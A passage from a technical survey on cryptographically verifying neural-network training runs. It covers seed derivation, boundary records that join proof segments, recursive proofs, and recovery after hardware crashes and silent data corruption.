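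They also propose a test of whether the trainer followed the claimed order. Models tend to show the strongest memorization of examples they have just seen. The verifier samples examples that supposedly belong to a segment and counts how many show a larger jump in memorization than the median training example. If the claimed order is false, about half should, and the chance that 70 or more out of 100 do is about 1 in 25,000. The test can only match examples to segments, so detecting a rearrangement inside a segment of 1,000 steps requires a replay or a proof.

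The 32-bit number that the trainer chooses is a weakness because it allows about 4.3 billion seeds, more than 4,000 of which would give a one-in-a-million order. Choi and colleagues include it so that developers can run several experiments on the same data. Their main aim was to prevent a prover from finding a second dataset that explains the same weights, and finding one is much harder than finding a mildly favourable order. Replacing the number with a declared attempt counter limited to 16 values would reduce the choice to four bits, but the trainer could still get new seeds by changing the data slightly. Removing any one of a million examples gives a million possible new seeds, and small edits to the text give many more.

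Tan and colleagues point out that adding privacy creates another problem. If the program derives the seed from a salted commitment, the trainer can try many salts and keep the one whose seed it prefers. If the program derives the seed from the data alone, a zero-knowledge proof has to show that the hidden data give that seed, which adds substantial work. Small datasets are vulnerable either way because the trainer can search through their possible orders. Ten examples, for instance, have only 3.6 million orders. Choi and colleagues allow a new seed for each batch of newly arrived data, provided that each batch is too large for such a search.

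Deriving the seed from a public randomness beacon prevents the trainer from choosing it. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses a beacon to choose which items of a private dataset an auditor will see. The data holder first registers its commitment with several independent servers, which must reject it if it arrives too late. The drand network publishes a new random value every three seconds, and the value published two rounds after the holder signs the commitment determines the sample. A trainer can produce a seed the same way by registering the dataset root and order rule as its commitment, then hashing the later beacon value with that commitment.

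The rule has to name the beacon round, because a trainer free to use any round could choose from 28,800 new seeds a day and all past values. The rule also has to limit the number of commitments, because a trainer can register many versions of the dataset and keep the one with the best draw. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for an audit that samples 10% of 1,000 items, ten of which are bad. A single draw misses every bad item 35% of the time, but a holder with five hidden attempts can find such a draw 88% of the time. To prevent this, each server accepts only one commitment under an agreed name, and a verifier checks what the servers hold under that name. If the holder abandons a draw it dislikes, the audit fails.

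This protection requires at least one honest server, too few colluding beacon operators to control the values, and someone to link the name to a real organization. Tan and colleagues object that a beacon adds outside dependencies and new trust assumptions to the training pipeline. Karamuk and colleagues needed only 0.2 seconds to commit to 100,000 items, so computation is not a serious obstacle. Their three-second rounds caused some registrations to miss the deadline, but a training run is less urgent than an audit, so its rules can name a round an hour or a day later.

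Joint coin-tossing lets the trainer and verifier generate a seed without a beacon. The trainer publishes commitments to the dataset and to a random number a. The verifier replies with a random number b. The trainer then opens the commitment to a, and both sides hash a, b and the dataset commitment to get the seed. Neither can steer the result, because the trainer fixed a before seeing b and the verifier chose b without knowing a. However, the trainer learns the seed first and could refuse to open the commitment if the seed is unfavorable, so the rules should count a refusal as a failed run.

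The main objection is that the verifier has to take part before training starts. Tan and colleagues note that a prover cannot practically retrain for every new verifier. Several verifiers can contribute numbers to a single toss, but anyone who arrives later has to trust that at least one of them was honest. *zkUnlearner* uses verifiable random functions, which produce one random-looking value for each key and input, with a proof that the value is correct. These functions have a similar timing requirement, because a trainer who already knew the inputs could try many keys and choose one that gave favorable values.

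For a model with many future verifiers, a beacon is usually better, and the trainer should register the data commitment and all the order rules first. A private contract between two companies can use a coin toss. In either case, one seed should serve the whole run. If the program drew a new seed after every restart, the trainer could crash the run on purpose to get another draw.

### Dropout and other randomness inside a step

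Seeds also affect the arithmetic inside each step, most often through dropout masks, which randomly select values to switch off. If the masks come from ordinary generators, the record has to store the generators' states, and any extra draw, such as one by code that prints a sample during training, changes all the later masks.

A keyed generator avoids this problem by deriving each mask directly from the seed, step number, device and purpose. A verifier can therefore recreate the mask for step 5,003 without running the earlier steps. Many training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate values and recomputing them for the gradient, and a keyed generator produces the same mask both times.

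If the key includes the device number, changing the number of GPUs can change a sequence's mask. For example, sequence 300 of a batch (counting from 0) goes to GPU 37 when there are 64 GPUs, but to GPU 75 when there are 128. Using the sequence's position in the whole batch instead avoids this. When several GPUs share one layer, the key should also identify which part of the layer the random numbers are for. The rule also has to specify whether the step number counts batches or updates, since the two differ after the loss scaler skips an update.

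A trainer who can choose the masks at each step has many more chances to grind than one who can choose only a single seed. Trying 1,000 seeds for a whole run gives about ten bits of choice. Trying two masks at every step and keeping the better one gives 10,000 bits over 10,000 steps, and only about doubles the computation. The proof therefore has to derive every mask from the committed seed instead of accepting masks as part of the witness.

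Deriving dropout masks inside a circuit can take a lot of computation. For a batch of 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long, a model with 4,096 values per token needs about 8.6 billion random decisions for each dropout layer. If the seed is public, the verifier can generate the masks and supply them as public inputs, since they reveal nothing about the data. The designer can also omit dropout, as many developers of large language models already do.

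Random noise added to gradients needs stricter treatment. Developers add it for differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one example. If the proof treats the noise as a private value, the trainer can choose noise that moves the weights to whatever values it wants, as it could with false moments. A public seed would prevent this, but outsiders could then calculate the noise and undo the privacy protection. A coin toss in which the trainer never opens its number a solves both problems, as long as the trainer proves in zero knowledge that the noise came from a and b. The same method suits a hidden data order, such as one produced by the private sampler that Akgül and colleagues seed with an undisclosed random number.

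## Writing the boundary record and checking that segments join

The moments, schedule, data order and seeds have to go into one record at each boundary. If the trainer commits to them separately, it can combine the moments from one point in the run with the data position from another. The record is only about a kilobyte because it contains hashes of the large items, not the items themselves. Hashing the record then commits the trainer to the whole training state and the rules in force.

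### The fields of the record

The table gives one workable layout. The run plan in the first row, committed before training, lists the stages, their lengths and data, and the changes allowed between them.

| Field | Contents | What can stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Run name, record format, hash of the run plan | The plan's contents |
| Previous record | Hash of the record at the boundary before | Nothing |
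| Weights | Merkle root of the 32-bit master weights | The weights |
| Optimizer state | Merkle root of m and v, with any per-tensor counters | All values |
| Remaining state | Hash of the loss scaler, router biases, averaged weights and generator states | All values |
| Counts | Batches processed, updates applied, Adam's counter, first step of the stage | Nothing |
| Schedule | Hash of the formula and constants, or root of the rate table | The rates |
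| Data | Dataset root, batch size, order rule | The examples |
| Data cursor | Pass and offset for each source, any buffered examples | Buffered examples, positions within sources |
| Seed rule | Beacon round or coin-toss commitments, and how to derive each seed | The seed, after a private coin toss |
| Step function | Hash of the exported program, number formats and rounding rules | The program, with the limits below |
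| Running totals | Counts needed for claims about the whole run | The totals |

The weights, the optimizer state and the remaining state each have their own hash, so when a stage change resets the moments, a verifier can see that the weights' hash stayed the same. A company that sells a base model can also open the weights for a customer without disclosing the moments, provided each hash has its own salt.

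The boundary record needs running totals when a rule sets a limit that spans segments. In Akgül and colleagues' system, for instance, a rule can cap the number of medical examples used in one pass through the data at 600. If a boundary falls in the middle of a pass and each segment counts from zero, the trainer can use 600 medical examples on each side and still prove that both segments obeyed the cap.

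Limits on computation, such as the EU AI Act's threshold of around 10²⁵ operations, have the same weakness. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proofs that enforce such limits throughout a run. Without a running total, a developer could split a run of twice the threshold into four segments that each stay below it.

Their proposal also lists what a trainer must commit to if it will later replay steps from saved checkpoints. The list includes the state of the optimizer, data loader and random components; the seed schedule; the number formats; and the order in which processors add numbers, which belongs with the step function.

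As with the moments, the encoding has to include each field's name and length. Otherwise the counts 12 and 3 could produce the same bytes as 1 and 23.

The joining check works without the hash of the previous record, but including it lets readers trace the records back from the last to the first. Readers can also detect a fork by finding two records with the same predecessor.

### Keeping fields private

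To keep a field private, the trainer publishes a salted hash of it and puts the contents in the witness. The circuit must then recompute the hash, which takes a lot of computation for 14 billion optimizer moments. Akgül and colleagues use hash functions designed for proof circuits, such as Poseidon, because ordinary ones operate on individual bits, which circuits handle slowly.

Salts can make the check reject segments that do join. If the trainer writes one record at the end of a segment and another, with new salts, at the start of the next, the hashes will differ even though the state is the same. Using a single record for both avoids this. A trainer who needs to change the salts must prove that both records open to the same contents.

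The counts should stay public because the verifier needs them to tell how long each segment was and whether the run reached its declared end.

Hiding the step function weakens the claim more than hiding the weights does. A verifier who sees only the function's hash learns that the same program ran at every step, but that program could contain an instruction to load stored weights at step 5,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's architecture private by writing the training step as a structured description and supplying it to the proof as private data. This is safe if the description's format allows only recognized training operations, since the trainer then can't express "load these weights". Otherwise, a reviewer both sides trust has to inspect the program and sign its hash.

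A private schedule raises a similar concern, because every rate in it could be zero. The proof should therefore establish a public property of the rates, such as their total over the stage.

### The joining check and the whole run

Number the records B₀, B₁, …, Bₙ, so that segment k runs from Bₖ₋₁ to Bₖ. The proof for segment k makes this claim:

> The prover knows a training state that opens Bₖ₋₁, a training state that opens Bₖ, and a series of steps from the first to the second. Each step applies the declared step function to the batch, learning rate and random values determined by the rules in Bₖ₋₁. Bₖ contains the same rules, and its counts, cursor and running totals are the ones these steps produce.

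To join two neighbouring segments, the verifier checks that the end record of segment k matches the start record of segment k+1. With a typical hash function, this means comparing two 32-byte values.

A claim about the whole run follows by induction. Suppose the verifier has established that an unbroken run leads from the declared first state to a state S, which Bₖ commits to. The next proof starts from a state S′ that also opens Bₖ. Since nobody can open a commitment to two different states, S′ must equal S, so the new steps continue the same run to Bₖ₊₁. Repeating the argument extends the run to Bₙ.

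When the commitments are hashes, this argument needs proofs that the prover *knows* the states, not just that suitable states exist. A hash is far shorter than a training state, so many states share each hash. Some state might therefore open Bₖ and lead to the weights the trainer wants, even if the trainer can't produce that state. If the proofs establish knowledge, a trainer who used two different states for one record would have to know two inputs with the same hash, which nobody has a feasible way to find.

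Each proof has a small soundness error εₖ, the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. If ε_c is the chance of breaking the commitment, the error for the whole run is at most:

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ + ε_c

The errors add up because a trainer who produces proofs in private can try to cheat on each segment, then return to honest training whenever an attempt fails. With cryptographic proofs, the total remains tiny. *zkLLMPoT*, which adds errors across the parts of a single proof in the same way, estimates about 127 bits of security for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, or an error of roughly 2⁻¹²⁷. A thousand segments with that error would total about 2⁻¹¹⁷.

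If the verifier instead replays random steps and treats any failure as final, the trainer gets no second attempt. A trainer who cheats on one segment then succeeds with probability at most that segment's soundness error.

### Fixing the first and last states

The induction also needs a first state that the trainer did not choose freely. Otherwise, a trainer could train a model on forbidden data, call the result its "initial weights", and train honestly from there. Every proof would still be valid, and every pair of records would still match.

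For a model trained from scratch, the plan should include a rule for generating the first weights from the committed seed. The verifier can run the rule or ask for a proof. A fine-tune can start from a public model whose hash anyone can check, or from the last record of another verified chain. The moments, counters and cursor normally start at zero, and the plan has to give starting values for everything else in the state, such as the loss scale.

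LoRA adds pairs of matrices, A and B, whose product is the change to the original weights. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang et al., 2026) takes randomly initialized A and B as inputs to its protocol. If a trainer could choose both, it could supply a finished fine-tune as the starting point. The usual convention draws A at random and sets B to zero, so the model starts unchanged. Under this convention, the record only has to fix the seed for A and the rule that B is zero.

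Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the proof of the first state a genesis proof. Before training, the trainer publishes:

h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(W₀) )

H is the hash function, W₀ denotes the first weights, and ‖ joins values end to end. The genesis proof checks all three parts. The formula has no separate entry for the moments, so the specification would have to state that they start at zero. A root of W₀ only fixes the first weights, so showing that they are random also requires a seed rule.

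The verifier should also check the end of the run. The count in the last record must match the length in the plan, because the trainer could otherwise stop early at a boundary where it preferred the model. The weights in the last record must also match the released file. Developers often release a 16-bit copy, while the record commits to the 32-bit master weights, so the chain needs another small proof that the released values are the rounded master weights.

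### Three segments and a change of stage

Suppose a run has two stages. Pretraining takes 2,000 steps, with 512 sequences per batch from a dataset of 1,000,000, and the trainer splits it into two segments. Fine-tuning forms a third segment of 500 steps, with 64 sequences per batch from a dataset of 100,000. Before training, the trainer commits to a plan that resets the optimizer's moments to zero at step 2,000 and gives the fine-tune its own schedule and data.

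| Field | B₀ | B₁ | B₂ | B₂′ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Weights | W₀ | W₁₀₀₀ | W₂₀₀₀ | W₂₀₀₀ | W₂₅₀₀ |
| Moments | Zero | M₁₀₀₀ | M₂₀₀₀ | Zero | M₂₅₀₀ |
| Adam's counter | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 500 |
| First step of stage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Schedule and dataset | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Fine-tune | Fine-tune |
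| Data cursor | Pass 1, 0 | Pass 1, 512,000 | Pass 2, 24,000 | Pass 1, 0 | Pass 1, 32,000 |

The first segment runs from B₀ to B₁ and the second from B₁ to B₂. The third starts from B₂′, which differs from B₂ in several fields, so it cannot join B₂ directly. A transition from B₂ to B₂′ fills the gap. It contains no training, only a check that:

- the hash of the weights and the global step are the same in both records;
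- the moments and Adam's counter are zero in B₂′;
- the new schedule, dataset, order rule and cursor are the ones the plan gives for step 2,000;
- every other field either stays the same or changes as the plan specifies.

The verifier treats the transition as another link in the chain. It checks the three segment proofs and the transition, confirms that each pair of neighbouring links shares the same record (B₁, B₂ and B₂′ in turn), and checks the first and last records. The induction works as before, except that a link can now be a series of training steps or a transition in the plan.

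This transition takes very little work because it never opens the weights. It copies their hash and replaces the hash of the optimizer state with the hash for all-zero moments, which anyone can compute from the sizes of the model's tensors. If the fields' hashes are public, the verifier can compare the two records' fields without a cryptographic proof. If the trainer publishes only the hash of the whole record, a small circuit has to open both records and compare their fields.

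The same arrangement works if different companies run the two stages. The second company needs the pretrained weights and the salt for their hash, but not the old optimizer moments.

Without a defined transition, a verifier might accept the mismatch between B₂ and B₂′ because the stage had changed, and the trainer could then replace the weights too. The plan also has to name the step, for the same reason that the trainer has to declare resets in advance.

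If the fine-tuning data does not exist when pretraining begins, the plan can leave its entry open and require the trainer to register the dataset and schedule before step 2,000. The new data seed then comes from a later beacon round. This weakens the claim, since the trainer may have chosen the data after seeing how pretraining went.

Other changes between stages need different transitions. A transition that averages four checkpoints, as K2-Horizon did, has four records as inputs, and all four need proven histories. The proof must also open the weights to check the averaging.

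### Recursive proofs and Kaizen

With a thousand segments, the verifier has to check a thousand proofs and compare all the records between them. Recursion replaces these with a single proof. At each stage of the recursion, the prover makes a claim with two parts:

> The prover knows a record P and a valid proof that the run leads from B₀ to P. One more step leads from P to the current record.

The circuit uses the same P in both parts, so the joining check happens inside the proof. The verifier sees only B₀, the current record and the latest proof, and the trainer can keep the intermediate records private.

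Verifying one proof inside another takes a lot of computation. Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, cuts this computation with a proof system tailored to gradient descent. The proof system uses sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a sum of many values to a claim about a single random point. The prover also commits to the new model after every step. In their tests, the tailored system was 43 times faster than generic recursion and used at least 224 times less memory.

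Their preprint reported 22 minutes of proving per step and a 1.36-megabyte proof that took 103 milliseconds to check. The figures given earlier match those that *zkLLMPoT* cites from the conference version. *zkLLMPoT* also lists 218 seconds for the commitment, and adding this would bring the conference version's total to about 18 minutes per step.

Kaizen proves mini-batch gradient descent on a committed dataset. Plain gradient descent has no moments, so a commitment to the model covers all the optimizer's state. Adapting Kaizen to AdamW would require adding m, v and the step counter to that commitment. Recursion makes every step a boundary, so the prover could otherwise choose new moments at every step.

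A claim that mini-batches come from a committed dataset does not specify which examples enter each batch, so a verifier who cares about data order needs a sampling rule in the claim. Kaizen allows training to continue for any number of steps, which is useful when nobody knows the length in advance. This also lets the trainer choose when to stop, so the claim should include a stopping rule.

*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) applies recursion to recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory, called the hidden state, from each item to the next. The prover uses Merkle trees to fold together the commitments and proofs from each step. For a model with 12 million weights, proving took 70.1 seconds per step, and the final proof was 165 kilobytes and took 20 milliseconds to check. Some training programs also carry the hidden state from one batch to the next, and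 their boundary records have to include it.

A prover can also combine proofs in a tree. At each node, the circuit takes a proof from record a to record b and another from b to c, checks that b is the same in both, and outputs a proof from a to c. Several machines can work on different parts of the tree at once. For 10,000 steps, the tree has about 14 levels, whereas a chain that adds one step at a time has 10,000. The number of levels can also affect security, because the usual arguments for recursive proofs recover the hidden states one level at a time and give weaker guarantees as levels are added.

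zkDL, the system of Sun and colleagues, handles many steps without recursion. The prover stacks the values from all the steps, then proves each type of calculation for the whole stack at once, in any order. For an 8-layer network with 10 million weights and batches of 64, this took less than a second per step. The comparison with Kaizen's 22 minutes is rough, since the networks differ and Kaizen's figure includes recursion.

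zkDL's proof does not follow the order of training, so it must include a separate check that the weights after step i are the weights before step i+1. If a run continues beyond the agreed number of steps, it needs another proof and a boundary record to join it to the first.

### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Verifiable Fine-Tuning, by Akgül and colleagues, proves LoRA fine-tuning with AdamW, so it must carry the optimizer's moments forward. At each step, the circuit checks that the batch belongs to the committed dataset, that the forward and backward calculations are correct within set tolerances, and that the moments and weights follow AdamW's equations with the declared constants.

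The batch sampler has two modes. In public mode, a published seed and the step number determine the batch, so anyone can recompute the sequence numbers. In private mode, the circuit draws the batch, and the proof shows only that the examples belong to the dataset and that their totals respect the caps. The private seed needs a safeguard against grinding, such as the coin toss described above. The caps are only upper limits, so a trainer can satisfy them while leaving out a kind of example completely.

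The prover folds the step proofs into one proof per epoch, then folds these into a final proof. According to the preprint's own measurements, with sequences of 2,048 tokens, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at LoRA rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16 (the rank sets the size of the added matrices). Private sampling raised the rank 8 time to 17.9 seconds. Folding 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and the final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took 181 milliseconds to check. The approximations in the circuit raised perplexity by 2% to 3%.

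Proving 10,000 steps one after another, at 16.8 seconds each, would take about 47 hours. But 10,000 steps does not match the experiments described, since one epoch on the main dataset of 200,000 examples takes only 3,125 steps at a batch size of 64.

The preprint's text is also unclear about how the steps join. It defines the model digest h in two ways. In one definition, h(t) is the hash of the weights at step t. In the other, each digest depends on the one before:

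h(t+1) = H( h(t) ‖ H(Δ(t)) ‖ η(t) ‖ meta(t) )

Here Δ(t) is the update, η(t) is the learning rate, and meta(t) contains details such as the step number and a commitment to the batch. Anyone with the released weights can recompute the plain hash, but checking the chained digest also requires hashes of every earlier update. Two runs that reach the same weights by different routes have the same plain hash but different chained digests.

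Neither version of h includes the moments, which have their own commitments. The public inputs fix only the weights of the starting state, and the published aggregation procedure takes only the model digests and data counts from each step proof. On this reading, the preprint leaves open whether the moments must start at zero and whether the aggregation circuit compares the moment commitments when it joins two proofs.

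If the circuit compares the moments at each join, only the starting moments are in doubt. If it compares only h, the trainer can choose new moments at every join and steer the weights as in the AdamW example above. The working code may handle both the start and the joins correctly. In the preprint's tampering tests, Akgül and colleagues changed the learning rate, β₂ and the choice of examples, but none of these changes would reveal false starting moments. A public commitment to the full starting state and a comparison of full boundary records at each join would settle both questions.

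The tolerances are another possible gap. As described, the circuit accepts each coordinate of the update if it lies within τ of the correct value, where τ is the sum of the softmax and rounding error budgets. The default budget for softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, is 0.003. Learning rates for LoRA are often around 0.0001, so if the tolerance applies to the weights, a trainer could shift each one by about 30 times the learning rate at every step, or 0.3 over 100 steps.

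Later checks that segments join would not catch this, because each record would contain the shifted weights. A safer design makes the approximate softmax and the rounding rules part of the declared step function, so that every step has exactly one correct result.

### What six systems commit to

Many descriptions of verifiable training leave out the optimizer's state. Peng and colleagues, for example, define verifiable training as certifying that the new weights came from the declared procedure, the committed data, and the agreed settings and architecture. Their definition omits the optimizer's starting moments. The table compares six systems on the parts of the record that matter most for joining segments.

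| System | Weights | Moments | Data order | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL, Sun and colleagues | Prover commits to stacked values from all steps | Optimizer agreed in advance; starting moments not stated in the overview | Dataset committed; order not stated in the overview | Learning rates agreed in advance |
| Kaizen, Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Commitment after every step | None in plain gradient descent | Dataset committed; sampling rule not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
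| SUMMER, Li and Fan | Commitments at each step, folded into a final one | Optimizer not stated in the abstract | Dataset committed; order not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract |
| VeriLoRA, Liao and colleagues | Original weights frozen; A and B updated | None in the update rule | Batches sampled from the training set; no sampling rule in the protocol's outline | One constant learning rate |
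| Verifiable Fine-Tuning, Akgül and colleagues | Digest defined in two ways | Separate commitments; starting value not stated | Public seed, or private draw with proof of membership | Checked against the committed rules |
| *zkLLMPoT* | Commitment to the finished weights | Outside the proof | Outside the proof | Outside the proof |

Using an optimizer that keeps no state makes segments easier to join but limits which training runs a system can cover. VeriLoRA uses plain gradient descent, so two segments can join on the LoRA matrices A and B, the frozen weights, the counts and the data position. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list it as proving a single LoRA step, although its protocol loops over many. Most developers fine-tune with AdamW, so a proof of plain gradient descent does not describe their runs.

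A chain of boundary records can use any of the five systems that prove training steps, as long as the circuit reads the complete starting state from one record and writes the complete final state to the next. *zkLLMPoT*, which proves a model's score instead of its training, can be used at the end of the chain. The auditor picks the test sequences only after the trainer has committed to the released weights. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds, however long training had lasted. If the proof uses the weights from the last boundary record, the verifier can connect the score to the training history.

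## Restarting after a hardware failure

The joining check assumes that each segment runs from one boundary record to the next, but hardware on a large cluster often fails partway through. The trainer then restarts from a saved state, which leaves steps that belong to no segment and gives a dishonest trainer a chance to continue differently.

### How often large runs fail

Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributes 78% of them to hardware.

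*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server. For 100,000 GPUs, the researchers estimate a failure every 18 minutes, nearly three times the rate expected from scaling up the smaller job. Restarting could take ten of those minutes, so the cluster would be training only 44% of the time.

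People also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across all of the company's language-model training jobs, of which 17.3% were manual restarts to change code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs started 28 times in ten days. Small runs stop too, and *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that was trained on 48 GPUs in seven segments because of engineering problems.

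These rates limit how far apart the saved states can be. Salpekar and colleagues put the average training step at about 20 seconds, so 1,000 steps take 5.6 hours. Nine failures a day means one every 2.6 hours on average. If they occur at random, only 12% of attempts at a 1,000-step segment would finish. Developers therefore save more often than every 1,000 steps. Meta's system saves the full state every 100 steps, and *FFTrainer* (2025) gives 30 minutes as the typical interval.

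### A crash at step 10,437

Suppose a run draws batches of 512 sequences from a dataset of 1,000,000 and carries leftover sequences into the next pass. The trainer saves and commits the state every 1,000 steps. After step 10,437, a GPU's memory fails and the job stops.

| Item | Record at step 10,000 | At the crash | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates applied | 10,000 | 10,437 | 10,000 |
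| Weights and moments | Committed and saved | Lost | Loaded from storage |
| Loss scale, generator states | Committed and saved | Lost | Loaded from storage |
| Data cursor | Pass 6, 120,000 | Pass 6, 343,744 | Pass 6, 120,000 |

Before the first new step, the program should hash everything it has loaded and compare the result with the record. This catches a half-written checkpoint, in which some GPUs saved their slices at step 10,000 and others still hold slices from step 9,000. It also catches missing items, such as the data position.

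All the restored items have to come from the same step. Meta's system saves the data position at every step because the file is small, so after a crash the newest saved data position can come from a later step than the newest saved weights. In this example, combining the weights from step 10,000 with the data position from step 10,437 would skip 223,744 sequences, more than a fifth of the dataset.

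The crash destroys 437 updates, or almost two and a half hours of work at 20 seconds per step. The trainer should still keep a log of the abandoned attempt, with these entries:

- the attempt's number and the record it started from, entered before its first step;
- hashes of the state and the batches at regular intervals, sent to another machine as training proceeds;
- the last completed step, the time of the crash and the reported cause;
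- any evaluation of the abandoned weights;
- the recovery rule that the trainer applied.

Evaluations belong in the log because a trainer who has seen the model's scores at step 10,400 may have reason to want a different continuation. The reported cause of a failure is weak evidence. Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 jobs that hung, and a hung job writes nothing to its logs until a timeout. A dishonest trainer can also kill a process and call it a crash. The recovery rule should therefore be safe whatever the cause.

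### Three recovery rules

| Rule | Steps repeated | Resulting model | What the trainer can choose |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Replay the same batches from step 10,000 | 437 | Same as without the crash, if the arithmetic is bit-exact | Nothing |
| Continue from step 10,000 with a declared change | Depends on the change | Different | The change, unless the plan fixes it |
| Commit every 100 steps and replay from step 10,400 | 37 | Same as without the crash, if the arithmetic is bit-exact | Nothing |

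Exact replay is the safest default. The step function has one output for each input, so the repeated steps must produce the same states as before. The trainer can check this against the hashes from the abandoned attempt. Each time Donaghy and colleagues resumed from the latest checkpoint, they compared hashes on the steps that both segments covered. ByteDance's engineers sometimes deliberately go back several steps after a manual restart to check that the loss curves match bit for bit. The replay tests by Xia and colleagues suggest that exact replay is practical for fine-tuning on matching machines.

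A mismatch can mean that a chip made an error in one of the attempts, that the saved state was incomplete, or that the arithmetic is not deterministic. In the last case, replaying the same batches still produces a new continuation, which the trainer has to record as a fork.

Exact replay doesn't work when the data caused the crash. If a damaged file stops the loader at batch 10,438, every replay will stop there too, so the trainer has to declare a change, such as dropping that batch. The declaration should identify the batch and whatever replaces it.

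The restored weights date from step 10,000, so they contain nothing learned from the 437 batches that the program processed after that step. A trainer may also be tempted to skip those batches because they have already been processed, but could then no longer claim that the final model was trained on every example.

In this example, committing every 100 steps reduces the lost work from 437 steps to 37. Saving the state doesn't have to slow training much. Wan and colleagues saved it at every step in the machines' own memory, with less than 0.9% overhead. Hashing can take longer. Donaghy and colleagues hashed the state at every step on ordinary processors, which took about six seconds of a typical 28-second step. Hashing only every 100th step would have reduced the average to about 0.06 seconds per step.

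More frequent commitments don't require more proofs. The trainer can log a hash every 100 steps and still prove 1,000 steps at a time, because the claim about a segment concerns its states and batches, regardless of which process computed them. The trainer can therefore combine frequent commitments with exact replay and use declared changes only when replay is impossible.

### When a faulty chip corrupts the committed state

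Some hardware faults give a wrong result without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta blamed it for six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one event every week or two when training Gemini. In Meta's newer job, numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven servers, but finding each cause took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million.

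Most damage is less obvious. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd and Wiesner introduced faults while training models of up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief spikes in the loss, and others left the weights permanently different. *TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade while others bias later updates.

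Suppose a chip miscalculates an update at step 9,640, and the trainer notices only after the crash at step 10,437. By then, an honest trainer has already committed, in the record at step 10,000, to a state that the step function could not have produced. The trainer cannot produce a valid proof of the segment from 9,000 to 10,000, and a verifier who replays it will find a mismatch.

To repair the chain, the trainer:

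1. replays the suspect segments on healthy machines and finds the one that doesn't match;
2. marks the record at step 10,000 as withdrawn, without deleting it;
3. returns to the record at step 9,000, which the replays have confirmed, and starts a new numbered attempt;
4. publishes a new record at step 10,000 that names the record at step 9,000 as its predecessor.

The repair discards 1,437 steps, or about eight hours of training. The chain now has a visible fork at step 9,000, with a log entry that explains it and a replay that supports the explanation.

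Restoring only the damaged weights from an older checkpoint and continuing would not fully undo the fault, because later steps have already used the bad values to compute gradients for other weights. A rule that let the trainer edit weights after a reported fault would also make it easy to insert a backdoor.

The verifier can't tell an accidental fault from a deliberate substitution by examining the damaged weights. As Wan and colleagues point out, one machine's bad gradient enters the update that all the machines share, so a single fault can change weights throughout the model. The verifier should therefore reject a wrong step even if the trainer blames a faulty chip. An honest trainer loses only computing time, because it can always return to a good record.

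That time grows with the delay before anyone notices, so the trainer should look for faults during the run. Altenbernd and Wiesner recompute the latest step when an update looks suspicious, which removed most of the harm in their tests. If the two results differ, the trainer should run the step on other machines before committing to either. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compares known faulty machines with healthy ones by running the same deterministic computation on both. Meta has a similar tool for finding bad servers.

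ByteDance finds the faulty machine by replaying the job twice, with the machines grouped differently each time. With 24 machines numbered from 0, engineers might first form six groups of four consecutive machines and find that the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. They then regroup the machines by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six. If the group with remainder 1 fails, the faulty machine is 13, the only one in both failing groups. The method assumes that only one machine is faulty, which Wan and colleagues say is typical.

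### Skipping batches after a loss spike

Trainers also change the run deliberately at a restart. When the loss jumped during PaLM's training in 2022, Google's team went back about 100 steps and skipped 200 to 500 batches. ByteDance's engineers still skip problematic batches or adjust settings after such spikes.

Skipping 200 to 500 batches of 512 sequences each would remove 102,400 to 256,000 sequences, between a tenth and a quarter of the example dataset. A trainer who wanted to leave out a particular kind of data could wait for a spike and skip the batches containing those data. A trainer allowed to skip any number of batches from 200 to 500 has 301 possible continuations, even when always resuming from the same step.

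Donaghy and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that skipped five optimizer steps whenever the length of the gradient, before clipping, exceeded 5. This happened twice, at steps 1,782 and 43,737, for a total of ten skipped steps out of 80,957. A verifier can check such a rule because the step function already computes the gradient. The trainer has nothing to decide during the run and can commit to the rule in advance as part of the step function.

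The exact wording of the rule matters. The same run had a gradient length of 7.06 at step 247, during warm-up, but Donaghy and colleagues list no skip there. The program presumably made an exception for warm-up that is missing from the written rule. A verifier who applied the written rule literally would skip five steps after step 247 and get a different model. The rule must also specify whether the moments, Adam's counter and the schedule advance during skipped steps.

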